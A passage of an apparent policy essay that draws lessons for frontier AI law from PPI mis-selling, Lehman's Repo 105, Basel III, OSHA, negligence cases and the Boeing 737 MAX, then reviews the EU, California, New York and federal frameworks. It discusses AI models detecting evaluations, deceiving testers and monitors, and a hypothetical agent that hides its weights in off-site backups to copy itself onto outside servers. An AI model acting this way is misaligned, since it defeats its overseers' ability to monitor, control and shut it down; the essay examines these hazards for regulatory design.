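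Customers could complain for free to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides cases by what is "fair and reasonable". It upheld 89 per cent of the PPI complaints it received in the year to March 2009. Its chairman had warned the FSA in 2008 that only a tiny fraction of the people the banks owed money were complaining. In August 2010 the FSA told firms to judge past sales by the Principles as well as the specific rules, and to consider compensating customers who had not complained.

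The British Bankers' Association challenged this in court on two main grounds. The first was that the law did not let customers sue over a breach of the Principles, so firms could not owe them compensation for one. The second was that the FSA had already decided what the Principles required of PPI sales when it wrote the specific rules, and could not add further requirements afterwards. Banks had trained their staff and designed their sales procedures around those rules.

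The judge, Ouseley, rejected both arguments in April 2011. He held that the bar on lawsuits did not prevent the ombudsman from considering the Principles when deciding what was fair. He called the Principles "the ever present substrata to which the specific rules are added", so a firm could comply with a specific rule and still breach a Principle. He also noted that industry had not wanted a comprehensive code, and that firms could have circumvented one.

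The banks' complaint about unfairness deserves some sympathy, since a company needs to know what its staff should say to customers. But the FSA had warned them in its handbook from the start that the rules were not exhaustive. It is also hard to believe that a bank needed a specific rule to know not to sell insurance to people who could never claim.

Ouseley's ruling is stronger evidence that principles have legal force than that they often catch problems the rules miss. He accepted that it might be "rare, even unheard of" for a firm that had complied with the rules to owe compensation under a Principle. One rule required firms to take reasonable steps to communicate clearly and fairly, and many bad sales probably broke it.

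When the court ruled, Fountain Court's *FSA wins landmark judicial review on PPI mis-selling* (2011) gave the estimated cost to banks of the FSA's measures as £1.1 billion to £3.2 billion. By the time the banks accepted the decision, customers had made more than 1.5 million complaints, according to the FSA. Firms eventually repaid about £38 billion. Some of that money followed a later Supreme Court ruling on hidden commissions, which rested on consumer credit law, not the Principles. Customers could submit claims until August 2019, more than 14 years after the FSA began regulating the sales.

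Principles worked slowly in this case, and only after the harm was done. That was tolerable because banks could repay insurance premiums with interest and customers could discover that they had lost money. If an AI system deceives people or replicates itself, the harm may be impossible to repay, and the people harmed may not discover it.

An AI law could still copy the wording of the FSA's handbook and make clear that a developer's duty to keep its models safe goes beyond passing every specified test. The EU's AI Act gives companies more protection than such a rule would, through its presumption of conformity.

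### How Lehman Brothers made its debts disappear

Detailed rules have the opposite weakness, because a company can obey their wording and still defeat their purpose. The American investment bank Lehman Brothers did this with a transaction it called Repo 105.

In a repurchase agreement, or repo, a borrower sells securities and promises to buy them back later at an agreed price. This is really a loan with the securities as collateral, so the borrower normally keeps both the securities and the debt in its accounts. American accounting rules let the borrower record a sale instead if it received too little cash to be sure it could buy the securities back. To qualify, Lehman handed over securities worth at least $105 for every $100 it received, when about $102 was usual.

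Lehman used the cash to pay off other debts just before the end of a quarter, when its debts were measured for its accounts. A few days later, it borrowed again and bought the securities back. Suppose a bank has assets of 1,000 and equity of 40, so its assets are 25 times its equity. If it moves 100 of assets off its books and repays 100 of debt, the ratio falls to 22.5, although the bank is no safer.

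Anton Valukas, whom the bankruptcy court appointed to investigate Lehman's collapse, reported in 2010 that the bank had removed about $50 billion from its balance sheet in this way at the end of the second quarter of 2008. This lowered its published leverage ratio, by its preferred measure, from 13.9 to 12.1. Lehman went bankrupt that September. Valukas objected mainly that Lehman had not told investors about the practice, whether or not it had applied the accounting rule correctly. The general duty not to mislead investors suited the case better than the detailed accounting rule.

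Lehman's trick depended on knowing when somebody would measure its debts. AI has a similar problem with evaluation awareness, in which a model detects signs that it is being tested. Regulators can make the trick harder by requiring banks to average their debts over every day of the quarter, and an AI regulator could supplement scheduled tests with records of how a model behaves in ordinary use.

### Buffers that do not depend on the cause

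After the crisis, regulators strengthened banks against losses whose cause they could not predict. The simplest measure was to require more capital. The Basel III agreement raised required equity from 2 per cent of risk-weighted assets to effectively 7 per cent (FSA, 2011). Equity absorbs a loss equally well whether it comes from fraud, a recession or a bad computer system. But the required amount depends on risk weights, which may be wrong, so regulators added other measures.

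A leverage ratio limits a bank's total assets relative to its capital, however safe the assets seem. Basel III set the minimum at 3 per cent, which allows assets of about 33 times capital. If this limit had applied to Northern Rock's common equity alone, the bank could have grown to only about £65 billion in assets, instead of the £113.5 billion it reached. The actual rule would have been somewhat looser because it also counts some other kinds of capital. Shin argues that a leverage limit is most useful during a boom, when it stops banks from building up debts they would later have to reduce in a panic.

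Critics object that the leverage ratio ignores risk. A bank at its limit has a reason to swap safe assets for riskier ones that earn more, since both need the same capital. Shin accepts that the ratio should supplement the risk-based requirement, not replace it. Each measure then limits the damage from errors in the other.

Liquidity requirements address the problem that brought down Northern Rock. Under Basel III, a bank must hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of severe withdrawals. Northern Rock lasted about five weeks after the markets froze. Another 30 days might have given the authorities until mid-October to find a buyer, although a buffer only delays failure unless someone uses the time to prevent it.

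In a stress test, a regulator specifies a severe event, such as a deep recession or the loss of wholesale funding, and the bank has to show that it would survive. The Turner Review recommended tests of this kind for liquidity. The regulator has to think of a loss of funding to test for it, but does not have to explain why lenders would stop lending. A test that covered only falling house prices would have missed Northern Rock's dependence on wholesale funding.

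Designing these measures thus takes less foresight than listing hazards. Designers still have to identify a few kinds of damage, such as losing money or running out of cash, but they prepare for that damage whatever its cause.

### What could serve as a buffer for AI

The nearest equivalent of a leverage ratio would be a limit on how quickly a developer can expand a new model's use, however well the model does in tests. The limit might cover the number of users, the amount of money an agent can spend without approval, or its access to critical systems such as power grids. The developer could raise the limit as it gained experience with the model. Like a leverage ratio, the limit would rest on fairly arbitrary numbers, and it would delay some harmless products. But it would reduce the damage from hazards the tests had missed, including ones nobody had thought of.

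The AI equivalent of a liquidity requirement could be a duty to be able to manage without the model. A hospital that relied on an AI system might have to show that it could work safely for 30 days after losing it. This would help whether the developer withdrew the model because of deception, a cyberattack or a court order. It would also reveal whether staff had lost the skills to do the work themselves. Officials would be more willing to order a dangerous model's withdrawal if they knew patients would not suffer as a result.

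Stress tests may be the most promising of the three. An official could tell a developer to assume that a model had deceived its testers and was now trying to copy itself, then ask what would stop it and how soon anyone would notice. Staff could rehearse the response with a harmless program in place of the model. The exercise tests the developer's defences, so it doesn't require an agreed test of whether the model can replicate autonomously. But the result would depend on the official's assumptions, and an official who underestimated the model's abilities would approve weak defences.

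A bank's capital is harder for AI developers to imitate. It can absorb almost any loss because all the bank's losses are in money, whereas the harms AI systems can cause cannot all be measured in one unit. A developer could hold reserves or insurance to pay for ordinary damage, but money set aside for injured customers would not stop a model that was spreading across the internet. The developer's limits on a model's use would also not bind thieves who had stolen its weights.

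Buffers also have to be in place before trouble starts, when they look like a needless expense. Northern Rock was at its most successful while its risks were greatest, and during those years politicians were asking the FSA to interfere less.

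## General duties and the limit of foreseeability

Buffers limit the damage when something unforeseen goes wrong, while a general duty makes a company responsible for preventing that damage, whatever the hazard. In practice, most such duties cover only hazards that somebody recognised, could have foreseen or could have discovered at the time. The same limit appears in AI law. For example, California's statute and Article 9 of the AI Act both refer to "foreseeable" risks.

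A hypothetical case shows the limits of each duty. A developer sells an AI agent that manages computer networks for businesses. At one customer's office, the agent hides its own weights and code among the files that a backup service sends off-site each night. It then restores them on outside servers and starts running there. In published tests, agents had copied themselves by breaking into vulnerable machines, but never through a backup service. One copy overloads a server that controls machinery in another company's factory, and the machinery injures a worker.

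In a second version of the case, researchers had published a paper describing the backup route a month before the injury.

### "Recognized hazards" in American workplaces

The US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 contains a "general duty clause". Congress added it as a catch-all because nobody could write specific rules for every kind of job, as Perry (2015) explains in *The OSH Act*. Employers must keep workplaces free of "recognized hazards" serious enough to kill or badly injure someone. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces the Act, has to prove four things:

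1. A condition in the workplace was a hazard to an employee.
2. The employer or its industry recognised the hazard.
3. The hazard was causing, or was likely to cause, death or serious physical harm.
4. A feasible precaution would have eliminated or materially reduced it.

It must also show that the employer knew of the violation or should have known.

OSHA can act under the general duty clause before an accident happens, even when the chance of injury is small. In one case, employees of a health care centre had a slight chance of catching hepatitis B, from which most people fully recover. The commission that reviews OSHA's decisions still counted the hazard as serious, because a few patients die or never recover. Safety+Health's *The General Duty Clause* lists hazards for which OSHA has used the clause because it has no specific rule, including combustible dust and diacetyl, a butter flavouring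 that can damage the lungs of workers who inhale it.

The duty covers only "recognized" hazards. OSHA can prove recognition with industry publications, earlier accidents and employees' complaints. Safety+Health's *OSHA's General Duty Clause* also lists company memos and reports of near misses as evidence. According to Safety News Alert, OSHA's manual for inspectors also accepts hazards recognizable by common sense. A hazard the employer knew about counts even if the rest of the industry did not know about it.

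The clause would not help the injured factory worker, because it makes employers protect only their own employees and the developer does not employ this worker. If the machinery had stood in the developer's own building, OSHA would have had to define the hazard. The industry recognises the danger of agents copying themselves, since the EU's Code of Practice lists self-replication, but nobody had recognised the danger of their doing so through a backup service. The outcome could depend on which description of the hazard the commission accepted.

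A voluntary code can have legal effects for companies that did not sign it. OSHA cannot enforce an industry standard, but it can cite one as evidence that the industry recognised a hazard.

The research paper would strengthen OSHA's case, though one month-old paper may not prove that a whole industry recognised the route. An email about the paper from one of the developer's engineers would be much better evidence. This gives companies an incentive to avoid reading about new hazards, or at least writing about them. Mukherjee and Chang argue in *Operational Agency* (2026) that a developer should not be able to claim ignorance of risks identified in its own system's logs, even if nobody read them. This would be only a partial remedy, because the developer would still choose what to log.

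### What is "reasonably practicable" in Britain

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 protects outsiders as well as employees. Section 3 requires an employer to run its business so that, "so far as is reasonably practicable", it does not expose people it does not employ to risks to their health or safety. A 1949 case about a coal miner's death, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, established that this phrase requires an employer to take a precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

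If an accident has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year and would cause £50 million of harm, the expected harm is £5,000 a year. A precaution costing £10,000 a year is probably still compulsory, because twice the expected harm is unlikely to be grossly disproportionate. The courts have not fixed the ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate.

The Act also eases the burden of proof on prosecutors, who have to show that the company exposed people to a risk. The company then has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. In the invented case, the developer could have kept the agent's weights where the agent could not read them. This would have blocked every way of copying them, including through backups, so the developer could have taken the precaution without knowing about the backup route.

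Foreseeability still limits general duties. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), a case about knitting workers whose hearing had suffered from factory noise, the Supreme Court held by a majority that whether a workplace was safe depended on the knowledge and standards of the time. The case arose under an older Factories Act that also used the phrase "reasonably practicable". Most employers could rely on an official code that treated 90 decibels as the limit, but two large companies that understood the danger better had to act several years earlier. On this reasoning, a leading AI developer with its own safety researchers would have to respond to a paper describing a new risk sooner than a small company would.

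The duty also grows as precautions improve. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that once a tool outperforms people at a reasonable cost, a company with a duty of this kind can no longer treat the tool as optional. If someone starts selling software that detects hidden copies of a model, a developer will need a good reason not to use it.

### Unsafe products in the European Union

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, requires companies to sell consumers only safe products. A safe product presents no risk, or only minimal and acceptable risks, under "normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use". The regulation would not cover the business agent unless consumers were likely to use it too. Lawyers also disagree about whether software sold by itself counts as a product under this regulation.

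Suppose the developer sells a home version that the regulation covers. Foreseeability here concerns how people use the product, not whether anyone could have predicted the hazard. If an agent endangers people while its owner uses it normally, it is unsafe even if no expert predicted the danger. Authorities could order the developer to withdraw the agent in both versions of the case. The paper would add a duty for the developer, because a manufacturer with reason to believe its product is dangerous must immediately correct the problem and warn people.

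This is the broadest test, but somebody has to discover the danger before anyone can act on it. A withdrawal order would also do nothing about copies already running on other people's servers.

### Negligence and the unread paper

The injured worker could sue the developer for negligence. A claimant has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and broke it by failing to take reasonable care, and that this caused harm of a kind a reasonable person could have foreseen. The American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula in 1947. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

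B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. In the numerical example above, the formula would not require the £10,000 precaution that British safety law probably would.

A company cannot narrow what counts as foreseeable by writing a short list of risks. As *Law at the Speed of AI* puts it, foreseeability is objective, and a document the defendant drafted does not settle it. A developer that left replication out of its safety framework could still be liable for it.

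The worker would also not have to show that anyone could have foreseen the backup route. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole in Edinburgh. A boy knocked one in, and an unexpected explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held that burns from a lamp were foreseeable, so the unusual way they happened was no defence. Injury from an agent running out of control is arguably foreseeable in the same sense.

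A general duty of care does not generally cover a hazard of a wholly unknown kind. In 1947 two English patients were paralysed after spinal injections. The hospital had stored the glass ampoules of anaesthetic in disinfectant, and the judge found that disinfectant had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. A textbook drew attention to the danger in 1951. In *Roe v Minister of Health*, Lord Justice Denning warned against looking at the 1947 accident "with 1954 spectacles", and the patients lost in the Court of Appeal because the hospital staff could not reasonably have foreseen the danger in 1947.

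A defendant who misses a published warning is not always negligent. In *Crawford v Charing Cross Hospital* (1953), a patient lost the use of an arm because of its position during an operation. *The Lancet* had described the danger about six months earlier, but the anaesthetist had not read the article. The Court of Appeal held that failing to read one article was not negligent.

An AI developer would have trouble relying on that decision. It employs people to follow research, and it sells models that can search a month's papers overnight. If courts expect professionals to use cheap and effective tools, a developer could hardly argue that it had too much to read. But a month might still be too short to confirm the paper's finding and fix the agent.

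Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, doubt that the law can keep relying on human foresight. They point out that liability for a human agent or a faulty machine already depends on what was foreseeable, and that AI agents choose their own methods. They also cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's argument that many, perhaps most, AI errors are unforeseeable unless people can understand how the system works. This is a serious problem for the customer, who may know nothing about the agent's weaknesses, but less so for the developer, provided courts ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable and not exactly how it came about.

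### Defects that nobody could discover

In much of the United States, a product's design is defective only if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the product's "foreseeable risks of harm". This requirement limits how far product liability can cover unknown hazards, even though it concerns the condition of the product more than the conduct of its maker.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly includes software. An injured person does not have to prove negligence. But in most cases the manufacturer can escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence does not depend on what the manufacturer itself knew.

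The European Court of Justice ruled in 1997, under the previous directive, that the relevant knowledge is the most advanced available, as long as it was accessible. Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the court, said a manufacturer could not plead ignorance of an American study in an international English-language journal. He contrasted this with a study by a researcher in Manchuria, published in Chinese in a local journal. A publicly downloadable paper on the backup route would probably defeat the defence.

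The paper's date matters less under the new directive. Under the old one, only knowledge available when the product went on sale was relevant. The new one also covers knowledge that becomes available while the manufacturer still controls the product, which can include having the power to update its software. A developer that sold the agent in January and kept updating it could be liable if a paper revealed the danger in June.

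Without the paper, the developer would argue that nobody could have discovered the backup route. The worker would reply that the defect was the agent's access to its own weights, which experts already knew to be dangerous. The developer's defence would be much stronger if nobody had conceived of the hazard.

Courts can go further and make manufacturers pay even for undiscoverable dangers. New Jersey's Supreme Court did so in the asbestos case *Beshada v Johns-Manville* (1982), partly to encourage companies to invest in safety research. Two years later it confined the ruling to the circumstances of that case. The research argument holds when a hazard is unknown because nobody has looked hard enough, but no company can budget for a danger it has no means of finding.

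### How aviation regulators write rules for new designs

Aviation rules provide a way to deal with novelty before a product goes on sale. When the American airworthiness rules lack adequate safety standards for an aircraft because it has "a novel or unusual design feature", the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must write extra requirements for it under a regulation called *Special conditions*. These must provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the ordinary rules.

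Most special conditions are mundane. The Department of Transportation lists a set for Boeing 737-10 seats that have airbags and face 49 degrees away from the cabin centreline. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2017) covered unauthorised access to the electronic systems of a Textron aircraft, and the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2019) covered the electronic flight controls of the Boeing 777-9.

Special conditions are as flexible as a principle but still give the manufacturer the advance notice that a rule would. However, they depend on somebody first recognising a feature as novel and important and reporting it to the right officials, which went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX.

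The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a pilot's command. The system relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. Faulty readings repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

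The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes a 2013 meeting at which Boeing employees worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". They planned to call the function MCAS inside the company and describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. A Boeing employee authorised to act on the FAA's behalf agreed to the plan.

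Boeing replied in 2020 that it had not hidden MCAS, and that its employees had repeatedly told the FAA about the system by name and called it "new". The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, supports part of this account. It found that the FAA was "not completely unaware" of MCAS, but that the information was fragmented and went to disconnected groups of officials.

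The reviewers believed that if the FAA's technical staff had understood the details of MCAS, they would probably have required an issue paper. In an issue paper, the FAA and a manufacturer work through a difficult question, which can lead to special conditions. The reviewers thought the paper would probably have revealed that the part of the tail that MCAS controlled could overpower the part the pilots used to raise the nose.

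MCAS also changed during development. According to a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface from 0.55 to 2.5 degrees and extended the system to lower speeds and altitudes, without adequately telling the FAA. Boeing assumed that pilots would react to a fault within four seconds. At 0.27 degrees a second, the surface would have moved about 1.1 degrees by then. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds, and MCAS could have moved the surface the full 2.5 degrees in that time.

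The FAA's procedure for modified aircraft made the danger harder to see. Officials examined the parts that had changed and any parts those changes affected. The examination did not cover the sensor, because it was the same as on the previous 737 and MCAS did not affect it, although the sensor could affect MCAS. Developers could make the same mistake with AI by testing a new model carefully but not the old backup software it can use.

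Boeing and the FAA both concluded that the certification had complied with the rules, as the committee's chairman complained to WHYY. The technical reviewers warned that compliance with every regulation "does not necessarily ensure safety". Congress responded in 2020 by requiring manufacturers to disclose any system that can affect an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA must also set milestones during certification for checking whether changes have made a system novel or unusual.

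An AI regulator could use special conditions for a model with new abilities, and repeated checks would suit models that change during development. But Boeing's engineers designed MCAS and knew what it was for, whereas a model's ability to replicate can emerge from training without anyone designing it, so even an honest developer might have nothing to report. The regulator would therefore need triggers that don't depend on the developer noticing anything new, such as a large increase in computing power or access to new tools.

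### Fair notice and excessive caution

Companies can object that a general duty punishes them for breaking an unwritten requirement. SeaWorld made this argument after a killer whale killed a trainer in Florida in 2010. OSHA had no specific rule about whales, so it used the general duty clause. A federal appeals court rejected SeaWorld's argument in 2014 by two votes to one, partly because the company's own records described earlier incidents, so it could have anticipated that it would have to do more.

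The court's answer works only for recognised hazards. This requirement makes the clause fair, but it also prevents the clause from covering dangers that nobody knows about. If a legislature removed the requirement, the clause would cover more hazards, but companies would have less warning.

General duties can also make companies too cautious. Suppose an agent would bring society benefits of 100 and cause expected damage of 30, and the developer would keep 20 of the benefits as profit. Society would gain 70 from the agent's release, but a developer that had to pay for all the damage would lose 10, so it would not sell the agent. Vague duties make this worse if the developer overestimates what a court will demand.

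Guidance can reduce both problems. A regulator that learned of the backup route could send the paper to every developer and set a deadline for responses. Nobody would then have to argue about whether the industry had recognised the hazard.

A safe harbour, which protects a company that has taken specified steps, gives more certainty. Employers who comply with a specific OSHA rule normally satisfy the general duty, but Perry notes an exception for those who know the rule does not adequately address the hazard. For AI, passing the published tests could protect a developer until it learned of a hazard the tests missed. But this would still reward developers for not looking for such hazards. A better safe harbour would protect developers that promptly report and fix the new hazards they find.

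Penalties can also depend on what the company knew. In 2025 OSHA could fine an employer up to $16,550 for a serious violation, and ten times as much for a wilful or repeated one. Even the higher fine would be trivial for a leading AI developer, but a legislature could adopt the same two tiers with larger fines.

Officials can also correct a problem without punishing anyone. If the developer could not have discovered the backup route, a fine would be hard to justify. An order to withdraw the agent and help find its copies would still be reasonable, because its purpose is to prevent further harm.

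## What current frontier AI laws list and what they leave open

As of December 2026, the EU's AI Act and California's *SB 53* are the main frontier AI laws in force. New York and Illinois have passed laws that take effect in 2027, and Congress is considering several bills. The AI Act gives developers a broad duty to deal with "systemic risk", limited by the Act's definition of that term. The American state laws list particular kinds of catastrophe.

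This section compares how these texts treat three hazards: autonomous replication, deception of the developer, and harm that comes in small pieces. An accounting agent would cause the third kind if it padded invoices to take $6,000 from each of 200,000 small firms. The total would be $1.2 billion, though no single theft would make the news.

### How the EU defines systemic risk

Article 55 of the AI Act places four duties on companies whose models carry systemic risk. As CSET (2025) summarises them, developers must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate possible systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. These duties name no hazards, so their scope depends on the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). The European Commission's Code of Practice breaks that definition into three conditions:

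- The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market.
- That impact can spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the model's developer through the companies that build on the model to their customers.

The Code sorts such risks into five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Almost any serious harm fits one of these, so the condition about capabilities excludes far more risks than the types do. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter called this condition the core of the definition, and they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to comply.

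Under this condition, once weaker models can also do something dangerous, a developer can argue that the danger is not specific to the most advanced models and is therefore not a systemic risk, even though more people are now exposed to it. In the experiment with four machines, for example, a model that runs on consumer-grade hardware copied itself. An official could reply that the advanced model copies itself more reliably or gets past better defences. This dispute doesn't arise for replication because the Code names it, but a developer could still make the argument about a hazard that nobody has listed.

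### Four specified risks and a search for others

Measure 2.1 of the Code requires signatories to always assess four specified systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It also sets out a separate process for identifying any others.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Code lists self-replication and deception as possible sources of this risk, so a signatory cannot leave them out because no accident has happened yet. But the Code does not treat them as separate risks, so a signatory could conclude that its model poses little danger of loss of control without setting a separate limit for self-replication or deception.

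To search for other risks, a signatory first lists risks of the five types that its model might cause, drawing on research, past incidents, near misses and anything relevant that the AI Office has communicated. It then considers the nature and sources of each risk and decides which ones are systemic. The developer of the accounting agent's model would find some useful prompts in the Code's appendix. The examples of risks include threats to economic security, and the possible sources include "lawlessness", a tendency to act without reasonable regard for legal duties. However, the developer could still drop the invoice fraud from its list if older models can pad invoices just as well.

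Once a signatory has identified a systemic risk, it must write scenarios for it, evaluate the model, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. Measure 4.1 makes this last step stricter for the four specified risks by requiring the signatory to define measurable tiers, which are levels of danger described by what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. For cyber offence, a tier might be the ability to break into a well-defended company network without help.

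The signatory must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. This is a good requirement for hazards that grow with capability, because it makes the signatory think about its next model while still testing the current one.

For any other risk, a signatory may use different "appropriate" criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The exception is reasonable, since a newly noticed hazard may have no measure yet. But CSET points out that fixing tiers beforehand is meant to stop companies from adjusting their tolerance when they want to release a model. A loosely worded criterion gives a company more room to do that and makes it harder for the AI Office to prove that it did.

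The Code's testing requirement also covers only risks that the signatory has already identified. Measure 3.2 requires "open-ended testing" aimed at finding unexpected behaviours and emergent properties, but this testing is part of analysing an identified risk, and its stated purpose is to improve understanding of that risk. If the signatory has identified hacking as a risk, for example, testers must explore the model's hacking ability freely, but the measure does not require them to test the model without a particular risk in mind.

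Testers looking for one danger may find another, which the signatory would then have to consider when it next compiled its list of risks. The Code's preamble also calls for interpreting the Code according to its purpose, and for precaution where science cannot yet support a complete assessment. An official could cite both principles against a company that ignored an unexpected result because the test was designed to look for something else.

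The AI Office has a more direct way to add a hazard. It could send all signatories a paper on a newly discovered danger without amending the Code, because they must take account of relevant information that the Office communicates. They would have to consider the danger, though they could still decide that it was not systemic. The Office would first have to know about the paper. In July 2025 the drafting chairs complained that it was "nobody's job" there to scan developments at the frontier, because the staff always had urgent deadlines. They recommended a foresight unit and an AI safety unit of 100 people.

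Meta said in 2025 that it would not sign the Code, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic expressed support. A developer that has not signed can dispute whether replication meets the definition of systemic risk.

### California's closed list

*SB 53* concerns "catastrophic risk". The statute's definitions, which the legal database CounselStack reproduces, set four conditions, and a hazard has to meet all of them:

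1. The risk is "foreseeable and material".
2. A frontier model would materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.
3. The harm would arise from a single incident.
4. In that incident, the model would give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or commit a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

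Evading control is the broadest item. It covers a model that copies itself to escape a shutdown, and it would cover a method of escape that nobody has thought of. So a closed list can cover some unnamed hazards if one of its entries is general enough. The evading-control entry fits the four-machine experiment less well, because the model was doing what its user had told it to do. A prosecutor would probably rely on the entry for cyberattacks instead, since the model broke into the machines without human intervention.

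The list has gaps that do not depend on any new technology. If a medical model miscalculated doses across a hospital network and killed 60 patients in one night, the risk would fall outside the definition. The model would not have helped with a weapon or escaped anyone's control, and an unintentional error is neither murder nor assault. The risk of a model deliberately burning down an empty warehouse complex worth $2 billion might also fall outside the definition, because the list of crimes omits arson.

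The padded invoices meet the conduct condition, since theft includes theft by false pretence, and they exceed $1 billion in total. But 200,000 thefts from 200,000 firms are hard to describe as a single incident. The statute does not define "incident", so a prosecutor could argue that one faulty model caused one long incident. A developer would reply that the legislature must have included the word "single" for a reason.

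One kind of "critical safety incident" that developers must report is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Only a foreseeable risk counts as catastrophic, so a disaster that nobody could have foreseen does not fall under that entry, even if it kills many people. Another entry would still cover a death if the developer had lost control of the model, and few companies would try to argue after a disaster that they didn't have to report it because it was unforeseeable. But a law meant to inform officials about dangerous models should not make reporting depend on whether the danger was foreseeable.

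The entry on deception has a similar weakness. It requires that the deception materially increase catastrophic risk, so all four conditions apply again. If the accounting agent hid its thefts from the developer's monitors, it would clearly be deceiving the developer, but the developer could still say that the deception raised the risk of many small losses, not of a catastrophe.

The statute applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, warned that more efficient training could bring riskier models below that threshold. The model in the four-machine experiment was almost certainly below it. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as

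6 × parameters × tokens

where a token is a word or part of a word. With 27 billion parameters, the model would have needed about 600 trillion tokens of training text to reach 10^26 operations, far more than developers have reported using. A hazard that California's law names can therefore appear in a model that the law does not cover.

California has a procedure for correcting the threshold. From 2027, its Department of Technology must report every year on whether to update the definitions of covered models and developers, and the legislature must adopt any change. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general update these definitions by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The annual review concerns who must comply, so it is not designed to add new kinds of catastrophe to the law's list.

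### How New York gave up a general prohibition

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, prohibited companies from deploying a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". According to the Future of Privacy Forum, penalties could be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that she signed the amended Act on 27 March 2026, and that most of the changes aligned it with California's law. The amended text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops the prohibition and copies California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, including the single-incident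 requirement. The maximum penalty is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The amended Act still requires more than California's in some respects. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours begin when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so delaying an official conclusion does not extend the deadline. Large developers must also file a statement identifying their owners and pay a share of the state's costs of running the scheme.

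The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later the attorney general announced a special unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). From 2028 the new state office for frontier AI will publish an annual report that gives anonymised information about incidents and recommends any changes to the Act. Unlike California's review, this report could recommend adding new hazards to the Act.

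### Bills in Congress and guidance in China

The FRONTIER Act is the federal bill most clearly derived from California's law. Six sponsors, three from each party, introduced it on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists them). It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". It would also require the largest developers to have licensed private organisations assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

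Both powers depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists the same crimes as California's law and the same entry on evading control, and PolicyRisk's *HR9925* gives the same damage thresholds and single-incident condition. An official who discovered an unlisted danger could not use the emergency power, however urgent the danger. A closed list therefore does more harm in the FRONTIER Act than in California's law, where it mainly limits what developers must write about and report.

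A month after the bill was introduced, one of its sponsors, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, seemed to find its list incomplete. He wanted to add language on containing models after an incident that involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that he hoped a committee would consider the bill in September.

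Senators were meanwhile discussing a duty of care. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block unsafe models, subject to challenge in court. The duty would be general in form, but its scope would again depend on what counted as catastrophic. Senator Ted Cruz, one of the negotiators, described the work as concerning biological or nuclear threats.

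*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills that existed by early December: a revised FRONTIER Act, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act goes furthest and would require approval before any advanced model is released, as the United States does for medicines. None of the three would override stronger state laws. According to BillTrack50, the original FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for frontier models.

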